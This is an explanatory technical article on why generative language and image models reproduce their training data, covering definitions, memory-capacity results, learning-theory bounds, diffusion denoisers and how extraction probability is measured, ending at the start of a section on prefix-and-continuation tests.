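# Preventing generative models from reproducing their training data: causes, collision bounds and formal guarantees

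## What counts as reproducing training data

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, pictures, music or software code resembling a large collection of examples. They include the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. People usually want something new from them and usually get it, but occasionally an output is one of the examples, word for word or with a few words changed. Researchers have proposed several mathematical guarantees against this, which rule out different things because "reproducing training data" can mean several different events.

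Developers train a generative model with an algorithm that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs share the statistical properties of the training examples. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, treat each training example as a sample from a distribution. A cat photograph in the training data is one draw from the space of possible cat photographs, and the algorithm estimates the distribution over that space from a finite number of draws. The finished model is also a distribution. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, writes it as p(y | x), the probability that the model produces output y when a user supplies a prompt x, such as a question, an instruction, or the opening of a text.

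What counts as one training example varies. For an image generator, it is a picture together with its caption. Developers may cut a long written work into pieces, as Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, so that a novel becomes many examples. A guarantee that protects one example may therefore protect a page of a novel but not the whole novel.

### From weights to an output

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A separate decoding rule picks one of them, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole continuation y of T tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

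$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A passage's generation probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so small differences at each token compound. If every token of a fifty-token passage has probability 0.99, the model generates the passage in about 60% of attempts. If every token has probability 0.5, it does so about once in a thousand trillion attempts.

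The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The same prompt then gives the same output each time, apart from small effects of hardware and numerical precision. The usual alternative, sampling, draws the next token at random according to the computed probabilities. Two runs of the same prompt can then differ, though *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) emphasises that the model itself has not changed between them. Many systems also trim the list of candidate tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and gives the rest probability zero. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines top-p sampling as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p.

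The support of a model's output distribution is the set of outputs with positive probability. For a given prompt, the support under greedy decoding is a single string. Untrimmed sampling gives every token some positive probability, so the support contains every string that can be formed from the vocabulary, including every training example. Such a system could produce any passage, so the useful question is how probable a given passage is. A guarantee that a passage will never appear requires a rule that removes it from the support, but a low probability is enough to guarantee that it will appear only rarely.

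### Memorisation, regurgitation, extraction and reconstruction

Cooper and Grimmelmann print a passage from a *New York Times* investigation of the taxi trade beside text produced by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The newspaper wrote that New York's "signature yellow cabs" had become "a financial trap for thousands of immigrant drivers". GPT-4's version of the sentence is identical except that it lacks the word "signature".

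Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish four terms that apply to such a case. Regurgitation occurs when a model outputs an exact or near-exact copy of a piece of training data, whatever the user intended. For example, a student might ask for help with an essay on taxis and receive the *Times* paragraph. Extraction is deliberate regurgitation, as when a user pastes in the opening of the article to get the rest. Reconstruction means recovering the passage from the model by any means, including prompting. Memorisation is a property that the model acquires in training and keeps whether or not anyone ever prompts it. A model has memorised the taxi passage if someone could reconstruct a (near-)exact copy of a substantial portion of that passage from the model.

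A model can memorise text without outputting it. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect analogy. Its database holds complete scans of the books, but its search page shows only snippets and permanently withholds some pages. A chatbot's operator could likewise block the taxi passage in every answer while the weights still encoded it.

"By any means" is hard to test, since nobody can try every means. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic definition, under which a model has memorised a training sequence if it assigns that sequence an unusually high probability, higher than general predictability explains. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a weighted die that lands on three 95% of the time. From here on, "memorisation" has this probabilistic sense.

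Researchers use "regurgitation" in different senses. Lemley and Cooper reserve it for unintended copying, whereas *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier usage that reserves it for text extracted by an adversary. A wider sense that covers copying whether or not anyone intended it is more useful for guarantees, because a bound on the probability of an output need not depend on intent.

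Some scholars doubt that recovering a passage reveals much about the model. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes the *Times*'s copyright, since its length, measured finely enough and suitably translated, spells out any article. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply with the example of a program that returns its prompt unchanged. It can "generate" any article but has memorised none, because the user supplied every word. In the taxi example, by contrast, GPT-4 continued with text that was in the article but not in the prompt.

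*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) accepts that weights encode information about training data but denies that this makes the model a copy. It argues that recovery procedures add prior knowledge and effort of their own, such as prompts that quote the work in question. An expert may be able to piece together a file that a disk's owner has deleted, so successful recovery does not show that the disk was still storing the file. This objection concerns the legal meaning of "copy". The technical definition still holds, provided that the weights, and not the prompt, supplied the distinctive words.

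### Exact and near-verbatim copies

The missing "signature" alone makes the output fail any test for an exact match. A near-verbatim copy differs from a training example by at most a stated small number of edits, so the definition must also specify how to count them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses two standard counts. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.

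Hamming and Levenshtein distance can give very different results for the same pair of texts. In the taxi sentence, the eight words starting at "its" are "its signature yellow cabs into a financial trap" in the newspaper and "its yellow cabs into a financial trap for" in GPT-4's version. If each word is a token, the Hamming distance is seven out of a possible eight, because dropping "signature" shifts every later word. The Levenshtein distance is two, because deleting "signature" and adding "for" turns the first passage into the second. With a tolerance of five edits, GPT-4's version counts as a copy under Levenshtein distance but not under Hamming distance.

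Counting near copies as reproduction also enlarges what a guarantee has to cover. By the formula of Cooper and colleagues, a fifty-token passage has more than a trillion neighbours within a Hamming distance of two if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense that a model would hardly ever produce, but the guarantee must still bound the total probability of the whole set, not just the probability of one exact copy.

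Length also matters, because any text repeats some existing strings, if only single words. Aerni and colleagues therefore count only matches of at least 50 characters; earlier work on extraction used 50 tokens, roughly 150 to 200 characters. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes how some researchers divide the edit distance by the length of the passage, so that five changed words count for more in a sentence than in a chapter. Pictures almost never match pixel for pixel, so every workable definition for them includes near-copies, with some threshold on visual distance.

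### Memory, predictability and chance

An output can match a training example for three quite different reasons.

The model probably memorized the taxi passage. There are countless good ways to write those paragraphs, and a model trained without the article would be unlikely to produce the newspaper's version.

Some texts are so predictable that almost any model would continue them the same way. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) includes prompts that begin a run of calendar days, the alphabet, or a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. Any competent model will continue these correctly, and the continuation will match some training example. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* that a model can reproduce such a sequence even if it never appeared in training, because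 knowing the template is enough. (They call this "reconstruction", which is not Cooper and Grimmelmann's sense of the word.) A request to repeat a given sentence also makes that sentence predictable to any model that follows instructions.

These cases limit Cooper and Grimmelmann's unqualified claim that regurgitation implies memorisation. The claim holds for a long, distinctive passage that the prompt did not contain, but not for the alphabet, at least in the probabilistic sense of memorisation. Researchers distinguish the two kinds of output by comparing training text with similar text from outside the training data.

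The third reason is chance. If a program with no access to training data draws a six-digit number at random, it has a one in a thousand chance of matching an entry on a list of 1,000 different six-digit codes. For long passages, the probability is far smaller. Fifty tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 reproduce a given passage with probability of about 10⁻²²⁵. But a language model is more likely to produce fluent text than a uniform draw is, which is why Cooper and colleagues, in their work on extractable memorisation, want to stop comparing models to a monkey at a typewriter that eventually types Shakespeare.

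The reasons a model reproduces training data call for different remedies. Changes to the data or the training algorithm can reduce memorisation but do little about predictable text, which a model trained without the example would produce anyway. The risk of a chance match depends on the number of examples and how widely the outputs spread, so a designer can reduce it by spreading the outputs over a larger set.

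### What a guarantee can be about

Reproduction harms several groups, who do not all need the same protection. A model may reveal a private person's contact details. Authors and publishers may find their work in the output of someone else's product. A user may publish an output, believing it is new text, and face the consequences of unintended copying. Cohen builds his framework around this user, whom he calls the blameless user.

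A guarantee can limit how much a model's weights depend on any one training example. The extreme case is to train a new model without the example, so that the weights don't depend on it at all, whatever prompt or decoding rule is used later. But Cooper, Choquette-Choo, Bogen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing material from the weights guarantees nothing about the model's outputs. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training data and the model might still generate something that resembles him, because models generalise from the remaining data.

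A guarantee may instead concern a single output, requiring that the probability of a copy for a given prompt be at most some small number. This is close to what a user who might receive a copy without knowing it wants, and an operator can pursue it without changing the model's weights, for example by filtering answers.

A low chance of copying in each answer does not ensure a low chance across all answers. If each answer has one chance in a million of containing a copy, independently of the others, then a million answers contain at least one with probability of about 63%. A copy can also be spread over several answers. A model that output one word of the taxi passage per answer would pass any test that checks answers one at a time, but a patient user could still assemble the passage. Cohen shows that a guarantee that looks strong can fail because it limits copying for one prompt but not across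 many.

Finally, a guarantee may concern the meaning of an output: its facts, plot, characters or style. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models often learn a document's facts and style without memorising its wording, so a model could restate the whole taxi investigation without sharing a long string with it. Cooper and Grimmelmann show generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, England. These are not memorisation, because no training image looks like them, but the character is easily recognisable. Counting edits does not detect this kind of similarity. Cohen instead assumes that the law supplies, for each work, the set of works "substantially similar" to it, and proves bounds on the probability that an output falls in that set. His theorems hold for any such set, but someone else must decide what it contains.

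## Why training makes models reproduce examples

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and the usual objective does not penalize raising it too far. A model that fully optimized this objective would produce only its training examples. Ordinary models stop well short of that, but they come much closer to reproducing some examples than others.

### The best fit to a finite sample

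Suppose the training data contain n different examples, x₁ to xₙ, and write q(x) for the probability that a model produces output x. Developers usually judge the fit by the average log-probability of the examples, which training tries to raise. (The "loss" of a language model is the same quantity with its sign reversed.) The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

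$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(x_i)\;\le\;\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q(x_i)\Big)\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{n}$$

The second inequality holds because the probabilities of n different outputs cannot add up to more than one. Both inequalities become equalities only if every example has the same probability and no other output has any, so the best fit is the empirical distribution, q(xᵢ) = 1/n. If an example occurs k times among the n items, a similar argument shows that the best fit gives it probability k/n.

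The empirical distribution can be a very poor estimate of the source. For example, a source might draw six-digit codes uniformly from a million possibilities, and a model might see 1,000 different codes in training. The best fit to those codes is the most extreme form of memorisation. It gives each of them probability 1/1,000, which is a thousand times too high, and gives the other 999,000 codes probability zero. The next code from the source will almost certainly be one that the model cannot generate.

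The same argument applies to each token that a language model predicts. A model that fits its training data perfectly gives each continuation a probability equal to the fraction of times it followed the prompt in that data. Thousands of continuations share the probability after the word "The", but only one follows thirty words of a distinctive newspaper article, so it gets probability one. A long quotation from a work is therefore an effective prompt for extracting the rest.

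Copying of this kind has no close parallel in classification, where a model can fit the label of every training picture and still label new pictures well. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a generator cannot do both, because one that fits its training data perfectly outputs only copies. They distinguish novelty, the absence of copying, from fidelity, the closeness of the outputs to the true distribution. Neither is enough alone, since pure noise has perfect novelty and copies of the training data have high fidelity.

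### What keeps a model from a perfect fit

Limited capacity is one obstacle to memorisation. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model of a given size can store. They measure how much of a text is memorised by how many fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model than without it. A text to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. To exclude savings that arise because the text is generally predictable, they subtract the bits that a reference model would also save.

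The cleanest measurement used random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, giving 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Small models of the GPT-2 design, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters (weights), were trained for a million steps on sets of different sizes. The models memorised small sets completely. On larger sets, the total information memorised rose to a ceiling and stayed there, at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 of these strings.

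The constant depends on the task. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts it at 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) at about 0.78 for random labels. Morris and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because training may not use the weights optimally. The estimates are of the same order of magnitude, and in all of them capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

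A large model's storage capacity is small compared with its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so it cannot have memorised more than a small fraction of its corpus. But if a distinctive fifty-token passage took 300 bits, the model could store nearly 100 million such passages. Limited capacity therefore prevents a model from memorising most of its examples, but any particular example could still be among those it memorises.

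Structure shared across examples also reduces copying. Learning spelling, grammar and common facts improves a model's fit on many examples at once, whereas memorising the wording of one paragraph improves it only on that paragraph. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, using deduplicated 64-token sequences from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. With very small training sets, they could always extract the second half of a sequence by giving the model the first half. The success rate fell as the sets grew, until it matched the rate on sequences the model had never seen. At that point, the successes were all on predictable text, and memorisation explained none of them.

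The models began to predict new text better at about the point where the training set contained more information than they could store. Morris and colleagues mention one theory, that a model without room to store items separately has to share information among them. The result holds for small models trained on perfectly deduplicated data, whereas the training data of commercial models still contains some duplicates.

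Finally, developers stop training long before the weights reach the best fit to the data, often after a single pass over much of it. How closely the model fits a given example by then depends on how often the example occurred and how the rest of the training affected that fit.

### Which passages a language model memorises

Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models in 2022 and found that memorisation increased with model size, the number of copies in the training data and prompt length. Other researchers retrained models on deduplicated text and found that privacy attacks succeeded much less often. In the survey *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) take this as evidence that duplication causes the problem.

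That fits the formula k/n, in which extra copies raise a passage's probability under the perfect fit. Extra copies also give the algorithm more occasions to move the weights towards that fit. The formula also implies that a fixed number of copies matters less in a larger corpus, an effect known as dilution. The model suite *Hubble* (2025) includes an experiment on dilution with eight models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, either from a standard corpus or from one with inserted passages. Because the researchers chose the passages and the number of copies, they did not have to infer the effect from text that happened to be repeated on the web.

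*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) tested whether the older findings hold across model families. It covered 20 models of up to 32 billion parameters, from six families with public training data. Each model received 32-token sequences from its training data, and the test was whether greedy decoding produced the next 32 tokens exactly. Within every family, the share of sequences reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Between families, it differed by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, trained only on program code, reproduced close to 10%. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger corpus. The families also differ in architecture and data cleaning, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

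Much of what passes this test is formulaic. In Pythia, a family of open language models, code, mathematics and similar structured text made up about three quarters of the memorised sequences. Free prose made up between 5.5% and 8.6%, with the higher share in the largest model. Code is often predictable, so the test overstates memorisation. Predictability alone has a harder time explaining the shift towards prose in larger models. Chen and colleagues also found that memorised sequences tend to consist of more frequent tokens, but the overlap was large, with some sequences of rare tokens passing the test and many sequences of common tokens failing it.

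Repeated passes over the data differ from duplication because they repeat every example equally. They therefore leave the best fit unchanged and only bring the weights closer to it. Gan and colleagues cite experiments by Lu and colleagues (2024) in which the number of facts a model stored grew in proportion to its size but levelled off with further passes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) quotes an extrapolation from the same work that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

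Inexact copies of a passage in the training data can also strengthen the trace it leaves in a model. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted a reference sequence in the training data along with altered versions of it, then measured how well a statistical test could tell that the model had trained on the sequence. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ten exact copies scored 0.90. With four tokens replaced in each copy, the score was 0.87. With 32 replaced, about a third of the sequence, it was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy. A program that removes only exact duplicates would therefore miss variants that together leave a stronger trace than one exact copy. However, a detectable trace may be too weak for the model to produce the passage.

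### How memorisation develops during training

Duplication cannot fully explain memorisation, because models also memorise some passages that appear only a few times in their training data. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases in Pythia, whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions of each model. For each model size, the researchers drew 128 sequences in four equal groups. Two groups contained sequences for which the finished model, given 32 tokens, could reproduce the next 32 exactly. "Recited" sequences occurred more than five times in the training data, and "recollected" sequences at most five times. The other two groups were controls, containing sequences with similar numbers of copies that the model could not complete. The researchers removed program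 code and repetitive patterns, so most of what remained resembled ordinary prose.

Their method divides each change in the loss on a sequence among the things that caused it: the individual examples in the training batch, and weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights. Each contribution has the form

$$\text{change in loss} = -\,\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

Here u is the part of the weight update due to one cause, and Φ is the direction in weight space in which the loss on the sequence rises fastest, averaged over the step. The update makes the sequence more probable if the cosine is positive and less probable (forgetting) if it is negative.

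In the Pythia model with one billion parameters, the loss on recited sequences diverged from the loss on control sequences after 256 training steps. The loss on recollected sequences diverged after about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, and its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. The model therefore began memorising before it had finished learning the general patterns of English, so a developer could not have avoided memorisation by stopping training once the model had learned basic grammar.

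Training on other data affected recited and recollected sequences differently. When a recited sequence appeared in a batch, its cosine with its own update was 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.25 for recollected sequences and 0.18 for controls. But from step 256 onwards, updates from other training data increasingly worked against the recited sequences, while this effect stayed near zero for recollected sequences and controls. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited passages need many copies because other data keep overwriting them, whereas recollected passages occupy directions in weight space that other data mostly do not affect. The overwriting was weaker in larger models, which may partly explain why they memorise more.

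The explanation has some experimental support. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used these quantities together with the loss predicted with 90.6% accuracy which sequences the finished model would memorise, compared with 84.4% for the loss alone. Setting a very small set of influential weights to zero removed the memorised sequences and barely changed the loss on the controls. An important part of the evidence is still indirect, because Eichin and colleagues inserted the sequences into a late batch of training data and simulated one update at each saved version of the model, rather than tracing each sequence's original occurrences. The simulation also left out the momentum term of the real algorithm. For 10 to 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised, they could not reproduce the exact completion, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

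### Whether accurate learning requires memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for some data no algorithm can avoid memorisation without losing accuracy, which would mean that memorisation is not merely a by-product of current methods. He considers classification, in which a learner sees n labelled examples and must then label new ones. The data fall into subpopulations, as pictures of birds can be grouped by species, pose and setting. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so many of the rare ones appear exactly once in a typical sample.

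Suppose one training picture shows a bird unlike any other in the sample. If birds of its kind make up about 1/n of all pictures, storing its label improves accuracy on future pictures by an amount of order 1/n. If they are far rarer, the label is practically useless. A single example does not reveal which is the case, so a learner that refuses to store the useless labels also loses the useful ones. In a long-tailed distribution, the subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n together make up a substantial part of the data, and losing them is costly. Feldman's theorem puts a price on it:

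$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[\text{examples seen once that the learner mislabels}]$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

In this formula, α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of one that appeared exactly once among n examples. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. Each example left unfitted then lowers accuracy by at least 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples appear once, and with ten equally common labels, a learner that did not fit them would be about 7 percentage points less accurate.

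The theorem assumes that the label of a rare example cannot be predicted from the rest of the data. The version for realistic data also assumes that fitting one member of a subpopulation improves predictions on the others. Language partly satisfies these conditions. It contains many rare names, numbers and facts that a model could not predict from the rest of the corpus. But most words in a rare passage can be predicted from grammar and context, and the theorem gives no reason to memorise those.

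Feldman's result is about memorizing labels, and a classifier that has stored the label "bird" for an odd photograph cannot redraw the photograph. The distinction between memorizing a label and memorizing the example is weaker for a language model, because the label is the next token and a passage is a series of labels. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first attempt to check the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by proposing that stored rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features.

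Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved a stronger statement, about whole examples. In one of their tasks each subpopulation has its own secret string of d random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and possibly with some bits flipped. The learner must then predict the next bit after some other beginning of the same string. If it has seen a single example from a subpopulation, it does not know which bit the test will ask for, so it has to keep nearly all of them. In the version without flipped bits, a learner whose error is within a small ε of the best possible must retain at least

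$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1-h(2\varepsilon)\bigr)\ \text{bits}$$

about that example, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). The first factor is the average length of an example. At ε = 0.01 the second factor is 0.86, so the model must hold at least 86% of the information in an average example.

In a second task, each subpopulation fixes a few of the d features, and the rest are random in every example and therefore irrelevant. A single example does not show which features are fixed, so a learner that has seen only one must store the random features too. Brown and colleagues show that an accurate model trained on n examples must contain information proportional to nd, the size of the entire training set, even for someone who already knows the true distribution. The bound holds for every learning algorithm.

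However, the need to store examples depends on having few of them per subpopulation. With as many equally common subpopulations as examples, about 37% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. Once the number of examples exceeds the number of subpopulations by a logarithmic factor, there are no such examples left to store. The proofs also assume that one subpopulation carries no information about another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language and images, but they expect weaker versions of the results to hold without it.

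Language models do not behave as the theorem would require of a near-optimal learner on such data, because a model with room for 0.002 bits per training token cannot store a fixed fraction of its corpus. Either the parts of real text share so much structure that far less storage is enough, or the models fall well short of the best possible accuracy on rare material, and probably both are true. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) finds it unclear whether the results apply to typical datasets. The theorems do establish that any general method for suppressing memorisation will lose accuracy on some kinds of data.

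These results are less informative about copying, because a bound on the information in a model's weights does not imply that anyone can extract it. Brown and colleagues recovered more than 97% of the bits of one-of-a-kind examples from small classifiers they had trained on artificial data, but they leave attacks on other learning algorithms to future work.

### The ideal denoiser of a diffusion model

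For diffusion models, the type of image generator to which Stable Diffusion belongs, it is possible to write down exactly what a perfect fit does. A diffusion model begins with random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. To train one, developers take a training picture x₀, scale it by a factor α_t and add noise of standard deviation σ_t to every pixel:

$$x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\,\varepsilon$$

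The entries of ε are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and a larger t means more noise. A network called a denoiser receives x_t and returns an estimate of x₀, and training minimises the squared error of that estimate. Many systems estimate the noise instead, which is equivalent. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all pictures that could have produced x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t.

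When the training set is finite, only n pictures could have led to x_t. Each had probability 1/n at the start, and picture xᵢ produces x_t with a probability density proportional to exp(−‖x_t − α_t xᵢ‖²/2σ_t²). Bayes' rule then gives the ideal denoiser:

$$D^*(x_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_t-\alpha_t x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_t-\alpha_t x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2\right)}$$

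The optimal denoiser's output, D*(x_t), is a weighted average of training pictures. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, express the same optimum as a "score", the gradient of the logarithm of the density of x_t. The score equals (α_t D*(x_t) − x_t)/σ_t², where α_t = e^(−t) and σ_t² = 1 − e^(−2t), so D*(x_t) can be calculated from the score and vice versa.

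If two pictures have one pixel each, with values 0 and 1, and x_t = 0.4 and α_t = 1, then the squared distances from x_t are 0.16 and 0.36. The weight on 0 is therefore exp(0.1/σ_t²) times the weight on 1, and this ratio grows as the noise level σ_t falls.

| Noise σ_t | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Denoised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
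| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The denoiser returns a blend of the two values at high noise and almost exactly the nearer training value at low noise, where each further step moves the sample closer to that value. The change is far more abrupt in images because squared distances add up over pixels. If each of 1,024 pixels contributed the same 0.20 difference in squared distance, the ratio of the weights at σ_t = 0.5 would be about e⁴¹⁰ instead of 1.5.

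A generator with the ideal denoiser therefore produces a training picture. Bonnaire and colleagues note that avoiding this would require a training set that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) cites work by Bertrand and colleagues showing that the exact solution for flow matching, a closely related method, also reproduces only training samples, so a network generates something new precisely when it fails to fit that solution.

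### Why trained image generators often avoid copying

Bonnaire and colleagues studied when copying begins during training. They trained denoisers on sets of 128 to 32,768 face photographs, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 faces and counted a face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They measured image quality separately by comparing the statistics of generated faces with those of real ones.

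A network with four million parameters generated its best faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the training set's size. It began copying training pictures after roughly 300 steps per picture, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and three million for 10,000. In between, it generated good faces that were not copies, and this interval widened as the training set grew. By these figures, with fewer than about 330 pictures, copying would start before quality peaked. Wider networks reached peak quality and began copying sooner.

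Larger sets delay copying even when the network sees each picture just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues used every picture in every step, so that at any given time each had appeared equally often regardless of the set's size, and the delay still grew in proportion to that size. This does not conflict with the findings on duplicated text, because the experiment varied the number of different pictures, whereas duplication increases the weight of one example relative to the others.

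This explanation depends on the shape of the ideal denoiser. In the example with two pixels, at σ_t = 0.1, it returns almost exactly 0 for x_t = 0.4 and almost exactly 1 for x_t = 0.6. Neural networks learn smooth functions long before they learn such jumps. A smoother curve through the same two points would return new values between 0 and 1. With many training pictures, the smooth part of the ideal denoiser is close to the ideal denoiser for the true distribution, while the jumps are specific to the training set.

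*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) works out this account mathematically for very wide networks. In that limit, training splits into independent components, each of which settles at a speed set by an eigenvalue λ of a matrix that compares every pair of noisy training pictures. The settling time is proportional to nm/(dλ), where n is the number of training pictures, m the number of noisy versions of each, and d the number of pixels. The eigenvalues form two groups. The large ones are of order nm/d, and their components carry the general features of the data and settle in a time that does not depend on n. The small ones are of order m, and their components carry the noise that distinguishes one noisy version of a picture from another and settle in a time of order n/d. If each picture appears with only one noisy version, the second group does not exist.

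Urfin and colleagues then tested whether the small eigenvalues cause copying. They trained an ordinary network of finite width on 256 faces, with a penalty that damps the components in the second group. The penalized network produced no copies in 10,000 training steps, whereas about half the outputs were copies without the penalty, and its error on new pictures was no worse. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations because the experiment changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. However, it used only one small set of small greyscale pictures, and the proof covers only networks so wide that their weights hardly move during training.

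Marion and Wu varied several factors at once on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, using 2,048 to 16,384 training pictures and networks of 3 to 201 million parameters. They confirmed that the onset of copying scales with the number of training pictures. Larger networks started to copy sooner but reached higher fidelity beforehand, so using a smaller network to delay copying can lower fidelity. They also found that the usual quality measures, which compare the statistics of generated pictures with those of a reference set, do not detect copying. The results were nearly the same whether the reference set contained training pictures or unseen ones, even as the network went from producing new pictures to producing copies.

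Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large diffusion models avoid memorising because their training ends long before copying would begin. This explanation is persuasive for the typical picture, but Bonnaire and colleagues cite several studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, reproduced a non-negligible part of their training data. The formula for the ideal denoiser suggests how both can be true. A picture that occurs k times in the training set has k times the weight in the average. A caption narrows the average to the pictures that match it, so if only one picture carries a distinctive caption, the effective training set for that prompt is that one picture. The onset times in these experiments come from sets of distinct pictures without captions, so they do not show how soon a network begins to copy a picture that is heavily duplicated or has a unique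 caption.

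## Measuring the chance that a model reproduces a passage

Anyone who has a language model's weights can calculate the probability that the model generates a given passage. A program feeds the passage through the model, reads off the probability of the actual next token at each position, and multiplies these probabilities. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It takes a single pass through the model and works even for passages whose probability is too low to estimate by sampling.

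### Repeated attempts

A user can ask for the same passage more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all m attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

With p = 0.001, about 4,600 attempts give a 99% chance of producing the passage at least once. For any small p, reaching 99% takes roughly 4.6/p attempts, so the number rises steeply as the model assigns a lower probability to each token of the passage.

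| Probability of each token | Probability of a 50-token passage | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 890 |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | 320,000 |
| 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

The formula applies to repeated random sampling from one prompt. Under greedy decoding, repeating the prompt gives the same output each time. But a chatbot answers many different prompts, and the passage has a different probability after each, so the chance that the passage appears in at least one answer depends mostly on how often users send one of the few prompts that make it likely.

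### Prefix-and-continuation tests

The probability depends on the prompt, so a test of memorisation has to fix one. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, which both researchers and developers use. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, prompts the model with the first 50, and checks whether the output matches the other 50 exactly.

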